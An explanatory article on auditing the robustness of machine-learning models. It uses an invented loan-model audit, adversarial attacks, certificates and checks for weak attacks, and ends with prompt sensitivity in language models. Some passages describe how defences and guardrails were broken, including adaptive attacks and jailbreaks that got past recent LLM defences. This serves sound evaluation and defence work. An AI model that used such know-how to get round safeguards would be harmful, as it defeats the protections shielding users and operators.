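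AURORA also penalizes changes that are invalid or too large, but only once their total distance from the original passes a threshold, which depends mainly on the typical size of the numerical fields. For the tree model, which used raw values, the threshold was about 1.3 million. The two attacks moved records by less than 10,000, so the penalty never applied, even to invalid records. For a neural network trained on the same traffic with rescaled values, the threshold was about 12, and the penalty cut one attack's score from 81% to 0.11%. Most of the difference between the two cases came from the choice of units. The attack on the neural network still changed 81 out of 100 predictions, and the tool then multiplied that rate by a small factor, so the 0.11% isn't a share of predictions. An auditor would do better to report how many valid changes succeeded.

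The drop from 76% to 5% may make the model look more robust than it is. Silva's software ran the attack first and then repaired the records to make them valid, which can undo a successful change even when a different, valid change would have worked. On the neural network, the repaired versions of the same two attacks changed no predictions, while a third attack, which builds valid records from the start, changed 11 out of 100.

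Zeng and colleagues measured this effect on a test set of about 26,800 Lending Club loans. When they ran an unrestricted attack and then discarded the invalid records, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When they instead corrected the records during the search and locked the fields that borrowers can't change, 2,832.3 attacks succeeded under the same size limit. An auditor who only filtered the results would have concluded that borrowers could almost never fool the model.

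Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether training a model to resist unrealistic attacks that take little compute to generate also helps it resist realistic ones. They trained models on each kind of attack, then measured the models' accuracy under a realistic attack.

| Task | Ordinary model | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
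| Detecting traffic from hijacked computers | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Detecting malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The unrealistic attack on network traffic never produced a valid record, but training on it fully protected the model against the realistic one. Both attacks worked mainly by altering the same field, the number of bytes sent from one port. In the malware test, the realistic and unrealistic attacks changed the files in different directions, and training on four times as many unrealistic examples made no difference. A lender that repairs its model against the broad set of changes therefore has to test it again against the feasible ones.

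### From 620 failures to 240

In the hypothetical audit, 620 applications fail when any field can change within a numerical limit. Suppose the auditor's software saved only the most damaging change for each application, and she rejects 540 of those changes, usually because the altered record contradicts itself. If she dropped those 540 applications, she would report 80 failures and repeat the mistake of filtering after the attack. She has to check each of the 540 for an acceptable change that still leads to a wrong decision.

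She first rules out impossible combinations, such as an instalment that doesn't fit the loan. This leaves 290 applications with no harmful change, and the count falls to 330.

Next she rules out changes that alter the correct decision. An overstated income is safe to include, because the applicant's real income hasn't changed. But a form that asks for $5,000 instead of $20,000 is an application for a smaller loan, and approving it may be right. Holding the amount and the term fixed removes another 90 applications and leaves 240. Striking out the 540 cases would have missed 160 of those 240.

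To find out what cheats could gain, she now allows changes only to the fields that applicants fill in, and counts only wrong approvals. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 applications deserve rejection. With these changes allowed, the model approves 110 of the 300. Of these, 20 need no lie, because the model wrongly approves them as filed. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for a mistake. Lying could therefore win at most 90 further approvals.

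### When the rules are too narrow

A serious objection to these rules is that each one lowers the count of failures, and the auditor may have written it only because she couldn't think of a way around it. The handwritten-digit defence that Gilmer and colleagues broke by altering backgrounds also failed, typically within six attempts, when they drew a line across the picture at a random place and angle. This required no knowledge of the model. The usual test had missed the weakness because its limit on the size of changes excluded such lines.

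Rules can also narrow an attack's search by accident. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran one malware attack that obeyed all of their written rules, but it altered only a few values, for which the rules were apparently easy to satisfy. AIMED, another attack, changed many others, including the functions a program imports from the operating system. The detector did slightly worse against AIMED after training on the rule-abiding attack than it did with no extra training.

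*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 literature review, warns that badly specified rules can let invalid records through or restrict the range of attacks too much. Researchers enforced rules that link several fields less often than any other kind, in 28 studies. Some newer methods learn the rules from data instead, including *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) and CaFA, an attack described in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026). This saves work and may catch links that an expert would forget. But past applications show only what applicants have already done, so rules learned from them could wrongly exclude a lie that nobody has tried yet.

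A better reply is to report several sets of changes, each contained in the one before. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) does something similar for credit scoring, phishing and hijacked computers, with ten threat models that give the attacker increasing capabilities. For the invented audit, the report would look like this:

| Changes allowed (invented audit) | Failures |
|---|---|
| Any field, within the numerical limit | 620 of 1,000 |
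| Only those that leave the record consistent | 330 of 1,000 |
| Only those that also leave the correct decision the same | 240 of 1,000 |
| Only those that applicants can make, counting wrong approvals | 110 of 300 |

A reader who distrusts the consistency rule can see that it removed 290 failures from the count. The lender can test the rule by submitting a form with 12 open accounts but only 9 accounts in total. If its system accepts the form, that combination is possible, and the failures that rely on it go back into the count.

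Nested sets also help to catch faulty searches. The larger set includes every failure in the smaller one, so if the software finds fewer failures in the larger set, it has missed some. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a model appears to do better against a stronger attacker.

The broad set does have to contain the realistic one, however, and a numerical limit doesn't guarantee that. In the malware study, the realistic attack moved files about 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless file, while the unrealistic attacks moved them about 0.02 times that distance. A small limit would have excluded all of those realistic changes. The loan auditor's broad set must likewise include the largest lie about income that a loan officer would believe. It will still leave out tricks that don't involve changing a field, such as applying in a relative's name.

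## What a maximal attack bounds

So far, the auditor in the invented example could check every allowed change. But a form with ten fields and 100 possible values in each has 10²⁰ versions per applicant. From here on, suppose that she could try only some of the changes, and that the 620 failures in the broad set and the 240 in the feasible set are the ones she found. Each of these failures is certain, because she can run the altered application through the model again and get the same wrong decision. The other applications may be safe, or they may fail under a change she never tried.

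### Floors and ceilings

Write *A* for the share of inputs on which an attack finds a failure, counting those that the model gets wrong without any attack. Write *C* for the share that certificates cover. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the model's output on an input. It helps here only if the output was right to begin with, so *C* leaves out proofs about wrong decisions. The true worst-case failure rate *W* then lies between two numbers that an auditor can measure:

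$$A\le W\le 1-C.$$

If the perturbation set includes every change that occurs in ordinary use, the typical failure rate *T* has the same ceiling:

$$T\le W\le 1-C.$$

*A* and *T* are both at most *W*, but either can be larger than the other. Suppose a fault in the auditor's software returns every application unaltered. The auditor would then count only the 50 applications that the model gets wrong as filed, while random everyday slips produce 70 wrong decisions. A weak attack can thus find fewer failures than ordinary use produces, so *A* is not an upper bound on *T* or *W*.

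Now suppose that certificates prove that no change in the broad set makes the model fail on 250 of the applications. The worst case for that set then lies between 620 and 750 failures, with 130 applications undecided. The feasible set lies inside the broad one, so the same 250 proofs hold for it too, but its worst case is only known to lie between 240 and 750 failures. The auditor could narrow this range by looking for proofs that cover only the feasible changes, since it is easier to rule out failures over a smaller set.

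There is no proof that ordinary slips can cause at most 240 failures, even though they all belong to the feasible set. The only proven ceiling on ordinary failures is 750, which is useless compared with a random sample's estimate of about 70.

Many published attack success rates exclude inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack, so they often need converting before they can be used in these inequalities. Excluding those inputs, the search in the broad set succeeded on 570 of 950 applications, or 60%, rather than 62%.

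### What certificates cover and what they cost

A certificate can be a single calculation. Suppose a model approves a loan when twice the income minus three times the debt is above zero, in rescaled units. An applicant has an income of 1.0 and debts of 0.4, for a score of 0.8, and each value can move by up to 0.1. The worst combination is an income of 0.9 with debts of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.3. The model still approves the loan, so no change in the set can reverse the decision.

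Interval bound propagation does the same for a neural network. It computes the range that each value can take in one layer, then uses those ranges to compute the next layer's. The ranges tend to be too wide because the method treats the values as if they varied independently. If two values both rise with income and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the difference may hardly change, but the computed range still covers the case where one is at its highest and the other at its lowest. A network can therefore be safe on an input and still get no certificate, which may be true of some of the 130 undecided applications.

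Developers usually have to train a network specially to get ranges narrow enough to be useful, and this training lowers its accuracy. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, compared several defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on attacked images, a method known as adversarial training, classified 84.22% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 35.94% for a network trained with a form of interval bound propagation. When every colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, the first network classified 49.43% of images correctly under one particular attack, though a better attack could lower that figure. For the second network, 25.82% of images were provably safe against any attack within the same limit.

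Randomised smoothing costs less accuracy. It adds random noise to a picture many times, has the network classify each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the picture hardly alters the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets at least a share *p* of the votes, no change with an ℓ₂ size below

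$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the radius *R* is 0.32. Nobody can count all possible noisy copies, so Jung and Szyller estimated *p* from 10,000 of them per picture, and each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the voting procedure. A company that certifies the vote and then runs the network once per input has no guarantee at all.

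Their smoothed network classified 74.41% of unaltered images correctly, and certificates at a radius of 0.25 covered 66.07%, so its worst-case failure rate at that radius is at most 33.93%. An attack broke 7.45% of the correctly classified images. Adding the images the network already got wrong gives a failure rate of about 31%, so the worst-case rate is between about 31% and 34%. These bounds are close, but they cover only tiny changes. An ℓ₂ change of 0.25, spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 colour values, moves each value by little more than one step out of 255.

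Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where proofs are possible, but they note that a proof usually covers only the examples the researchers tested. The 250 certificates don't cover the next person who applies. If the 1,000 applications are a random sample of the lender's business, the auditor can estimate that she could certify between 22% and 28% of future ones, but she would still have to compute a certificate for each new applicant to know which ones she can certify.

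When the set is small enough, the simplest proof is to try every possibility. Suppose that applicants can misstate only their housing, type of employment and income, and that these fields have 4 options, 6 options and 100 believable values. Each application then has 2,400 versions, and the auditor can easily run all 2.4 million versions of 1,000 applications through a credit model. The floor and the ceiling then meet, so she knows the exact worst case for those three fields.

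### When a failed attack is good news about ordinary use

The inference from a powerful attacker's failure to safety in ordinary use is valid under three conditions:

- The perturbation set contains the changes that occur in ordinary use.
- The search finds nearly all the failures that exist in the set.
- The search counts the same kind of failure that the claim is about.

The set of allowed attacks can leave out ordinary errors without anyone noticing. Suppose incomes on the form run from 0 to $200,000 and the attack may move each by up to a tenth of that range, or $20,000. A clerk who drops a zero turns $60,000 into $6,000, a change of $54,000, which even the most thorough search within the limit would miss. The auditor can easily check for this by testing whether her rules allow each slip she has collected from real records. If they exclude any, the set is too small to support a claim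 about ordinary use.

The fraud search in the loan audit counts only wrong approvals, so even if it found none, a rounded income could still cause the model to reject someone who deserves a loan. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that missed failures for a less obvious reason. The developers of one defence had tested it with an attack that pushed the model away from its own prediction rather than away from the true answer. When the model was already wrong, the attack could make it right, and the test counted the corrected image as a success for the defence. After Zimmermann and colleagues changed the attack to push the model away from the true answer, the defence did drastically worse.

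Completeness is the hardest condition to meet. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, use the term "obscurity" for the failures that exist but that an attack misses. If *O* is their share,

$$W=A+O,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\le A+O.$$

The attack's result is an upper bound on ordinary failures only when *O* is zero. An auditor can't observe *O*, but certificates limit it to 1 − *C* − *A*. In the loan audit, that limit is 13 percentage points for the broad set and 51 for the feasible one. She has good reason to say her search of the broad set was fairly complete, but for the feasible set she has to rely on other evidence about the quality of the search.

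### How attacks miss failures

The same paper shows how large obscurity can be. Uesato and colleagues took published defences for image classifiers, reproduced the attacks the defences' developers had used, and then tried stronger attacks with the same limit on how much the image could change. The first three rows are for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the other two are for CIFAR-10.

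| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing the image as a JPEG | 15% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding it at random | 36% | 1% |
| Cleaning it with a second network | 75% | 0% |
| Redrawing it to resemble the training data | 75% | 10% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | 51% |

The earlier tests had failed for different reasons. The developers of the cleaning network computed harmful changes for the undefended classifier and then fed the altered images to the defended one. Their defence also beat more than 100 attacks in a competition, but the attackers didn't know which defence they were attacking. Uesato and colleagues treated the cleaner and the classifier as one network, ran a standard gradient attack on the whole, and reduced its accuracy to zero.

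JPEG compression rounds numbers off, so an attacker can't compute gradients through it. The failures are still there, but gradient attacks no longer find them. Uesato and colleagues got around this with a method that nudges all the pixels in random directions, compares the model's scores, and moves the image in whichever direction does more harm. Adversarial training held up against this method, which broke only 0.2% of images that a gradient attack had not already broken. This suggests that the gradient attack had found most of the failures.

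They also examined a detector that flags images unlike the training data. It caught 99.7% of altered images while raising false alarms on 1% of clean ones. When they changed the attack to look for images that both fooled the classifier and resembled the training data, the detector caught none.

This last test was an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited value, because existing attacks come with settings that suited earlier defences. The same problem has appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

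### Checking the search

Some checks take little effort. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps in an attack. If this turns up more failures, the attack had stopped too early. They also recommend random search, with a few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred inputs. If a random change breaks an input that the attack did not, the attack could be better. The loan auditor can do a similar check with data she already has. All 70 applications that failed under a random slip should be among the 240 that failed in the feasible set, because every slip is a feasible change. If one is missing, her search of the feasible set overlooked a failure.

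She should also combine her attacks by counting an application as broken if any of them breaks it. Suppose that one attack on the broad set breaks 560 applications and another breaks 410. If 350 applications fail under both, the two attacks together break 620, so the correct floor is 620 rather than the 560 she would report from the better attack alone.

These checks catch an attack that is worse than some other attack. They can't show that every attack is missing the same failures. To find that out, the auditor needs a model with failures that she knows about, and Zimmermann and colleagues devised a way to make one:

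1. Take an image and draw random altered versions of it, some well inside the allowed limit and some exactly on it.
2. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the slightly altered versions from those on the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this new network, starting from the unaltered image. Every version on the limit is now a failure that the attack could find.
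5. Repeat with other images and record how often the attack finds a failure. Anything below 95% is a fail.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this to the published tests of 13 defences, and 11 of the tests failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. For one of the remaining two, the attack found a planted failure only 4% of the time because a programming mistake altered the model while the attack was running. With the mistake fixed and more steps allowed, the attack found a planted failure every time, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

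The planted failures mustn't be too easy to find, so Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack gets. For one of the two defences whose tests passed, random search found a planted failure more than 75% of the time, so passing meant little. The other was the defence whose attack mistakenly targeted the model's own prediction instead of the true label. The planted networks always classify the starting image correctly, so the prediction matches the true label and the test can't reveal this mistake.

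Passing the check is therefore necessary but not sufficient. An attack that fails the check can still find real failures, as did four of the improved attacks that broke these defences but fell short of 95%. The check matters for the inputs on which an attack finds nothing.

The method assumes a network with a particular kind of last layer, and many credit models aren't networks. A loan auditor could still use the idea by adding a rule to a copy of the model, such as approving anyone who reports exactly seven years in their job and a rented home, and checking whether her search finds it. She should plant several rules of varying difficulty, since one that depends on a single field would be too easy to find.

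An attack's strength also depends on the software that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which has compared 102 attacks on nine image networks. For each network and each size of change, AttackBench takes the best result that any of the attacks achieved, then scores each attack by how close it comes. One well-known attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of times an attack restarts. An auditor with the second version could have rated a fragile model as robust even if she used it correctly. But AttackBench measures attacks only against each other, so if all 102 miss a failure, the best of them can still score 100%.

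### A worst case that is also an average

The usual worst-case score, like *W*, is still an average over inputs. Uesato and colleagues distinguish it from the worst result over all inputs as well as all changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]\;\le\;\max_{(x,y)}\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big),$$

where ℓ is the loss from an error. If every error counts as 1, the right-hand side is uninteresting, because it equals 1 for any model that ever makes a mistake. It becomes useful when some errors cost far more than others.

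The average can also hide whom the failures affect. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 loan applicants are self-employed, and that 190 of them are among the 240 failures in the feasible set. Their failure rate is then 95%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. The overall rate would be the same 24% if the failures were spread evenly, so the auditor should break it down by group.

Jung and Szyller want to expose such weak spots by planting them. They give 1% of the training images a wrong label, usually the one that an earlier model ranked second most likely, and call these images canaries. After training, they keep the canaries for which the model has learned the wrong label, then search for a small change to the image that makes the model predict the original label. With adversarial training, the search succeeded on 91.10% of these canaries. An ordinary attack with the same size limit succeeded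 on 36.82% of the test images that the model had classified correctly. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation misses systematic failures.

This comparison isn't fair, however, because the ordinary attack moves the model from a right answer to a wrong one, while the canary search moves it from a wrong answer, which it has memorised as an exception, to the right one. By the definition of the worst-case failure rate, the canary search repairs a failure. If the model has learned to label one picture of a cat as a dog, the picture still looks like a cat, and thousands of other cats in the training data have the correct label, so it's not surprising that a small change brings back the right answer.

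Jung and Szyller picked canaries from images for which the model's predictions were already uncertain, but their results suggest that this isn't the main reason the canaries are easy targets. When they chose images and wrong labels at random, the search still succeeded on 80% of the canaries that the model had learned. That figure is rough because the model had learned only 3% of the random canaries, or about 15 images.

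The two rates also have different denominators, which affects the comparison between defences. For a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the search succeeded on 63% of all the canaries planted, compared with 61% for the model with the 91.10% rate. TRADES looks much safer when only learned canaries are counted, with a rate of 64.29%, because the TRADES model had learned 98% of its canaries and the other model 67.40%.

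The 91.10% is therefore neither an estimate of nor a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate for ordinary images. Jung and Szyller write that their audit "makes no statement about an average sample". The audit is a good test of certificates, because each certificate applies to a single image, whatever its label, and one counterexample would refute it. The search never overturned a canary's label within its certified radius. Under randomised smoothing, the average radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images, so the certificates covered much smaller perturbations where the model was weaker.

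### Finite tests and the NIST proof

A chatbot accepts free text, which makes exhaustive testing hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. On 9 June 2026, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), an article in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*, and adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A version that Vassilev (2025) circulated under the same title sets out the steps:

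1. Treat the guardrails as a checker that confirms a statement when it has a valid proof.
2. For a forbidden prompt *x*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. A program could then run through all prompts and proofs until the checker confirms one, and output that prompt.
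4. This program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits when *n* is a million. For large *n*, a program shorter than *n* bits would output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction.

The checker therefore can't confirm some true statements about the length of computer programs, but a guardrail doesn't need that information to block a harmful prompt. A chatbot that refuses every request follows a finite rule and nobody can jailbreak it, yet the theorem applies to its checker too. NIST's stronger conclusion, that some prompt will always get through, needs a further argument about guardrails that let useful requests pass. Vassilev offers an informal one, that people can phrase a harmful request in endlessly many ambiguous ways. This is plausible, and the long record of broken defences supports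 it better than the theorem does.

Vassilev also considers real systems, which limit the length of prompts, and notes that no organisation could test every prompt that fits. This follows from counting alone and applies equally to a loan form with 10²⁰ versions. So a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, can't prove a chatbot safe by failing to break it. NIST recommends that red teams keep searching, that developers use the findings to update the guardrails, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. This is good advice whether or not one accepts the broader reading of the theorem.

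The proof gives no failure rates, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often ordinary users will get a harmful answer. As Vassilev points out, it also gives no method for finding a prompt that works. It also doesn't rule out certificates for limited sets of changes. The 250 certificates in the loan audit cover numerical fields that move within fixed limits, and a theorem about which statements a checker can confirm doesn't invalidate them.

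## Measuring how results vary in ordinary use

The only proven upper limit on wrong decisions caused by ordinary slips is 750 in 1,000, so the loan auditor needs a realistic test to estimate how often these wrong decisions happen.

### Building a realistic sample

She first has to decide which applications the result should cover. Branch staff catch some mistakes before a form reaches the model, so a sample from the branches would be a poor guide to applications made online.

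Next the auditor collects real mistakes. The lender already has some, because customers call to correct their forms. But people mostly report mistakes that hurt them, and a customer who got a loan thanks to an out-of-date balance has no reason to call. Checking a random batch of forms against payslips and bank statements takes longer but avoids this bias. Each mismatch gives a wrong value and the right one, and she can introduce the same kind of mistake into other applications.

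She then weights the slips by how often they occur. Suppose that 60% are rounded incomes, 30% are mistyped postcodes and 10% are out-of-date balances. The 70 failures in the invented audit might break down like this:

| Slip (invented audit) | Applications | Wrong decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded income | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Mistyped postcode | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Out-of-date balance | 100 | 25 | 25% |
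| All | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |

The model gets 5% of applications wrong even without a slip, so the first two kinds of slip seem to do no harm, and out-of-date balances account for all 20 extra failures. If the auditor had given the three kinds equal weight, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do with their kinds of image damage, she would have reported 11.7%.

The 7% also depends on the assumption that every application contains exactly one slip. If only a third of them do, the expected failure rate across all applications is about 5.7%. The auditor therefore has to defend her claim that the variation is realistic, just as she has to defend the limits of an attack. She should state where the slips came from, when she collected them and how she weighted them. The claim can also become outdated. For example, if the lender adds a postcode finder to its website, most of the mistyped postcodes will disappear.

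### When there are no usage data

A lender with a new product has no record of its customers' mistakes. The auditor can give 50 people the same set of payslips and bank statements, ask them to fill in the form, and see where their answers differ. She can also run a small pilot or use error rates from a similar product, as long as she says so.

If she can't estimate the frequencies at all, she can still report a range. If her list of slips is complete and each application contains one, the overall rate must lie between the lowest and highest of the three separate rates, here 5% and 25%, whatever the mix. She should then test each kind of slip equally often and apply any weights afterwards, because 100 out-of-date balances are too few to measure a rate precisely. If the lender would make the same decision at 5% as at 25%, it doesn't need the usage data.

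### Intervals and the rule of three

Another random sample would give a slightly different number of failures, so the auditor should report an interval. For *k* failures in *n* independent trials, with *p̂* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Across many repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. The interval runs from about 5.6% to 8.8% for 70 failures in 1,000, and from about 17% to 34% for the 25 failures among 100 out-of-date balances.

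The interval accounts only for chance in which slips are drawn. If the auditor has the wrong mix of slips, a larger sample will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

The rule that it takes about 3/*r* trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of *r* also works in reverse, giving an upper limit after *n* such trials. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

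$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests of harmful output from language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit is 0.57%, and if it gives none to 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. The rule slightly overstates the limit for small samples. For 20 trials it gives 15%, while *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the exact limit of 13.9% for a test of that size.

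A model can easily get a clean result by luck. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model which gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of giving none across the 313 test prompts in StrongREJECT.

These formulas assume independent trials. If the auditor tries ten slips on each of 100 applications, she doesn't have 1,000 independent trials, because an applicant far above the approval threshold will probably be approved all ten times. In the extreme case where the ten results for each application always agree, a test with no failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3% rather than 0.3%. The auditor can avoid this problem by trying only one slip on each application.

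### Matched controls

When an attack succeeds, the auditor should find out whether the careful search was necessary or whether any change of that size would have done the same damage. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) used two controls that work well for this. He attacked flyvis, a network whose wiring follows a map of the fruit fly's visual system, and some conventional networks trained on the same task. The networks estimate motion in a film, and the test films showed stripes moving in one direction.

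1. The attack looked for a small change in brightness that made a network report a direction more than 90° from the true one. Dhawan narrowed down the smallest limit, ε\*, at which the attack succeeded.
2. For the first control, he added random noise of amplitude ε\*, with ten draws for each combination of network and stripe contrast.
3. For the second, he added plain stripes moving the opposite way and found how strong they had to be to reverse the answer.

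For flyvis, ε\* was between 21% and 27% of the stripes' contrast at all but the highest contrast, where the attack failed within the largest limit he tried. The noise reversed none of 660 answers. If the draws were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the reversal rate. But the draws came from only 66 combinations of network and contrast, so if the ten draws for each always agreed, the bound would be about 4.5%. Either way, noise with the same maximum as the attack rarely or never reverses the answer.

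Noise spread evenly between −ε\* and ε\* has a root-mean-square size of only 0.58ε\*, while an attack can use the full ε\* at every point, so the two are not perfectly matched in size. Random changes of exactly plus or minus ε\* would be a stricter control.

The plain stripes had to be about twice as strong as the attack to fool flyvis, and up to about four times as strong to fool the smallest conventional network. The plain stripes that fooled flyvis had around half the contrast of the original stripes. Dhawan points out that an opposing pattern of that strength cancels the original, so the film no longer has a clear direction of motion. The plain stripes therefore fooled flyvis only when the film had almost no right answer, while the attack worked at half that strength.

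The loan auditor can use both controls on the 90 wrong approvals that applicants could get by lying. For each one, she changes the same number of fields by similar amounts, but picks the fields and directions at random. She also tries a lie that requires no knowledge of the model, such as adding 20% to the stated income. Suppose the random changes produce 4 of the 90 approvals and the simple lie produces 50. Applicants could then get most of these approvals without searching for the right lie. If the simple lie had produced only 2, the lender would have more reason to worry about leaks of the model's inner workings.

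For language models, an ordinary paraphrase is often a better control than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) found 14 effects of targeted prompt changes that were significant relative to that variation, but 12 of them were no longer significant relative to the effects of paraphrasing. The paraphrase comparison also used a stricter statistical test, so the choice of control may explain only part of the difference.

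### Rewording prompts for language models

People ask for the same thing in different words, and a language model may give them different answers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation. A model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, *h*, which changes from layer to layer. If two prompts with the same meaning differ by Δ*h*, the difference in the log probability π of a given next token is at most roughly

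$$|\Delta\log\pi|\lesssim\|\nabla_h\log\pi\|\,\|\Delta h\|.$$

In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance ‖Δ*h*‖ grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. A high bound allows different answers but doesn't prove that they occur, so an auditor still has to measure them.

The largest recent measurement comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. They had one model write ten new versions of each of 12,000 instructions, a second answer all 132,000 prompts, and a third score the answers from 1 to 100. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from about 9 points on health questions to 14 on logic puzzles.

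Xie and colleagues describe the new versions as realistic, but they told the rewriting model to make them very different from the original. Some imitate legal contracts or bury the task in unrelated history. Few users write like that, yet each of the five styles makes up a fifth of the rewrites. They also gave the scoring model all 11 answers to an instruction together and told it to give different scores for even subtle differences, which probably increased the spread.

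They also report that instructions with higher average scores have more stable scores, and call this a scaling law. Some of this relationship is arithmetic. If ten answers score 90 and the eleventh scores 20, the low score reduces the average from 90 to 84 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 20.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five older models on multiple-choice medical exam questions, 100 per condition, after replacing medical terms with synonyms or rearranging the sentences. The share of valid responses fell by 2 to 3 percentage points with synonyms and by 5 to 6 with rearranged sentences. GPT-3.5, for example, fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with synonyms and to 94.2% with rearranged sentences.

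These drops are much milder than the paper's conclusion suggests, which is that minor changes in phrasing make medical models unsafe. If each rate comes from 100 questions, the confidence intervals for 99% and 94% overlap, running from about 95% to 99.8% and from about 87% to 97%. Some of the changes may also have altered the meaning of the questions. In one of the paper's examples, "stethoscope" replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body.

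Doctors can serve as a control for whether rewording a case changes its meaning. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) changed the tone in which patients described their symptoms and compared the care that models and physicians recommended. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o matched the reference answers 91.7% of the time, and the clinicians did so 90.5% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points when patients used colourful language, and changes in tone hurt its results much more than the clinicians'. This is stronger evidence of a real weakness than a drop in exam scores, because patients do talk in different ways and the doctors mostly coped.

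Exam questions are a poor substitute for the questions patients write. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers to technical and plain questions, and to positive and negative framings, using the same clinical trial abstracts each time. Any consistent difference in the answers then comes from the wording rather than the evidence.

Stronger models can be very stable, at least on some tasks. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with either no added instructions, an expert persona or a fixed answer format. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy was equivalent within 2 percentage points in all nine comparisons. The small models also showed no significant differences, but none of their comparisons passed the equivalence test. An auditor who wants to claim that wording doesn't matter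 needs an equivalence test, because a study that is too small will usually find no significant difference even when wording does matter.

The LSAT result doesn't show how these models respond to patients. Leading models got 97% to 99% of the questions right, which leaves little room for variation. Three sets of instructions are also a narrow sample of how people write.

### The worst of several prompts

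An older result is still cited as evidence of extreme sensitivity to wording. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a test set, and people checked that the meaning stayed the same. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers with its own, with a score of 50 meaning that it judged the two equally good. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18 across all 11 wordings, the original and its paraphrases. It scored 9.38 on the worst wording of each request and 54.86 on the best, a gap of 45.48 points.

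A user who picks one of the 11 wordings of each request at random can expect the average score, 29.18. Users would get the worst score, 9.38, only if they picked the worst wording of every request, and the worst wording is hard to recognise. When Cao and colleagues showed the model its best and worst wordings of a request, it picked the better one only 59% of the time.

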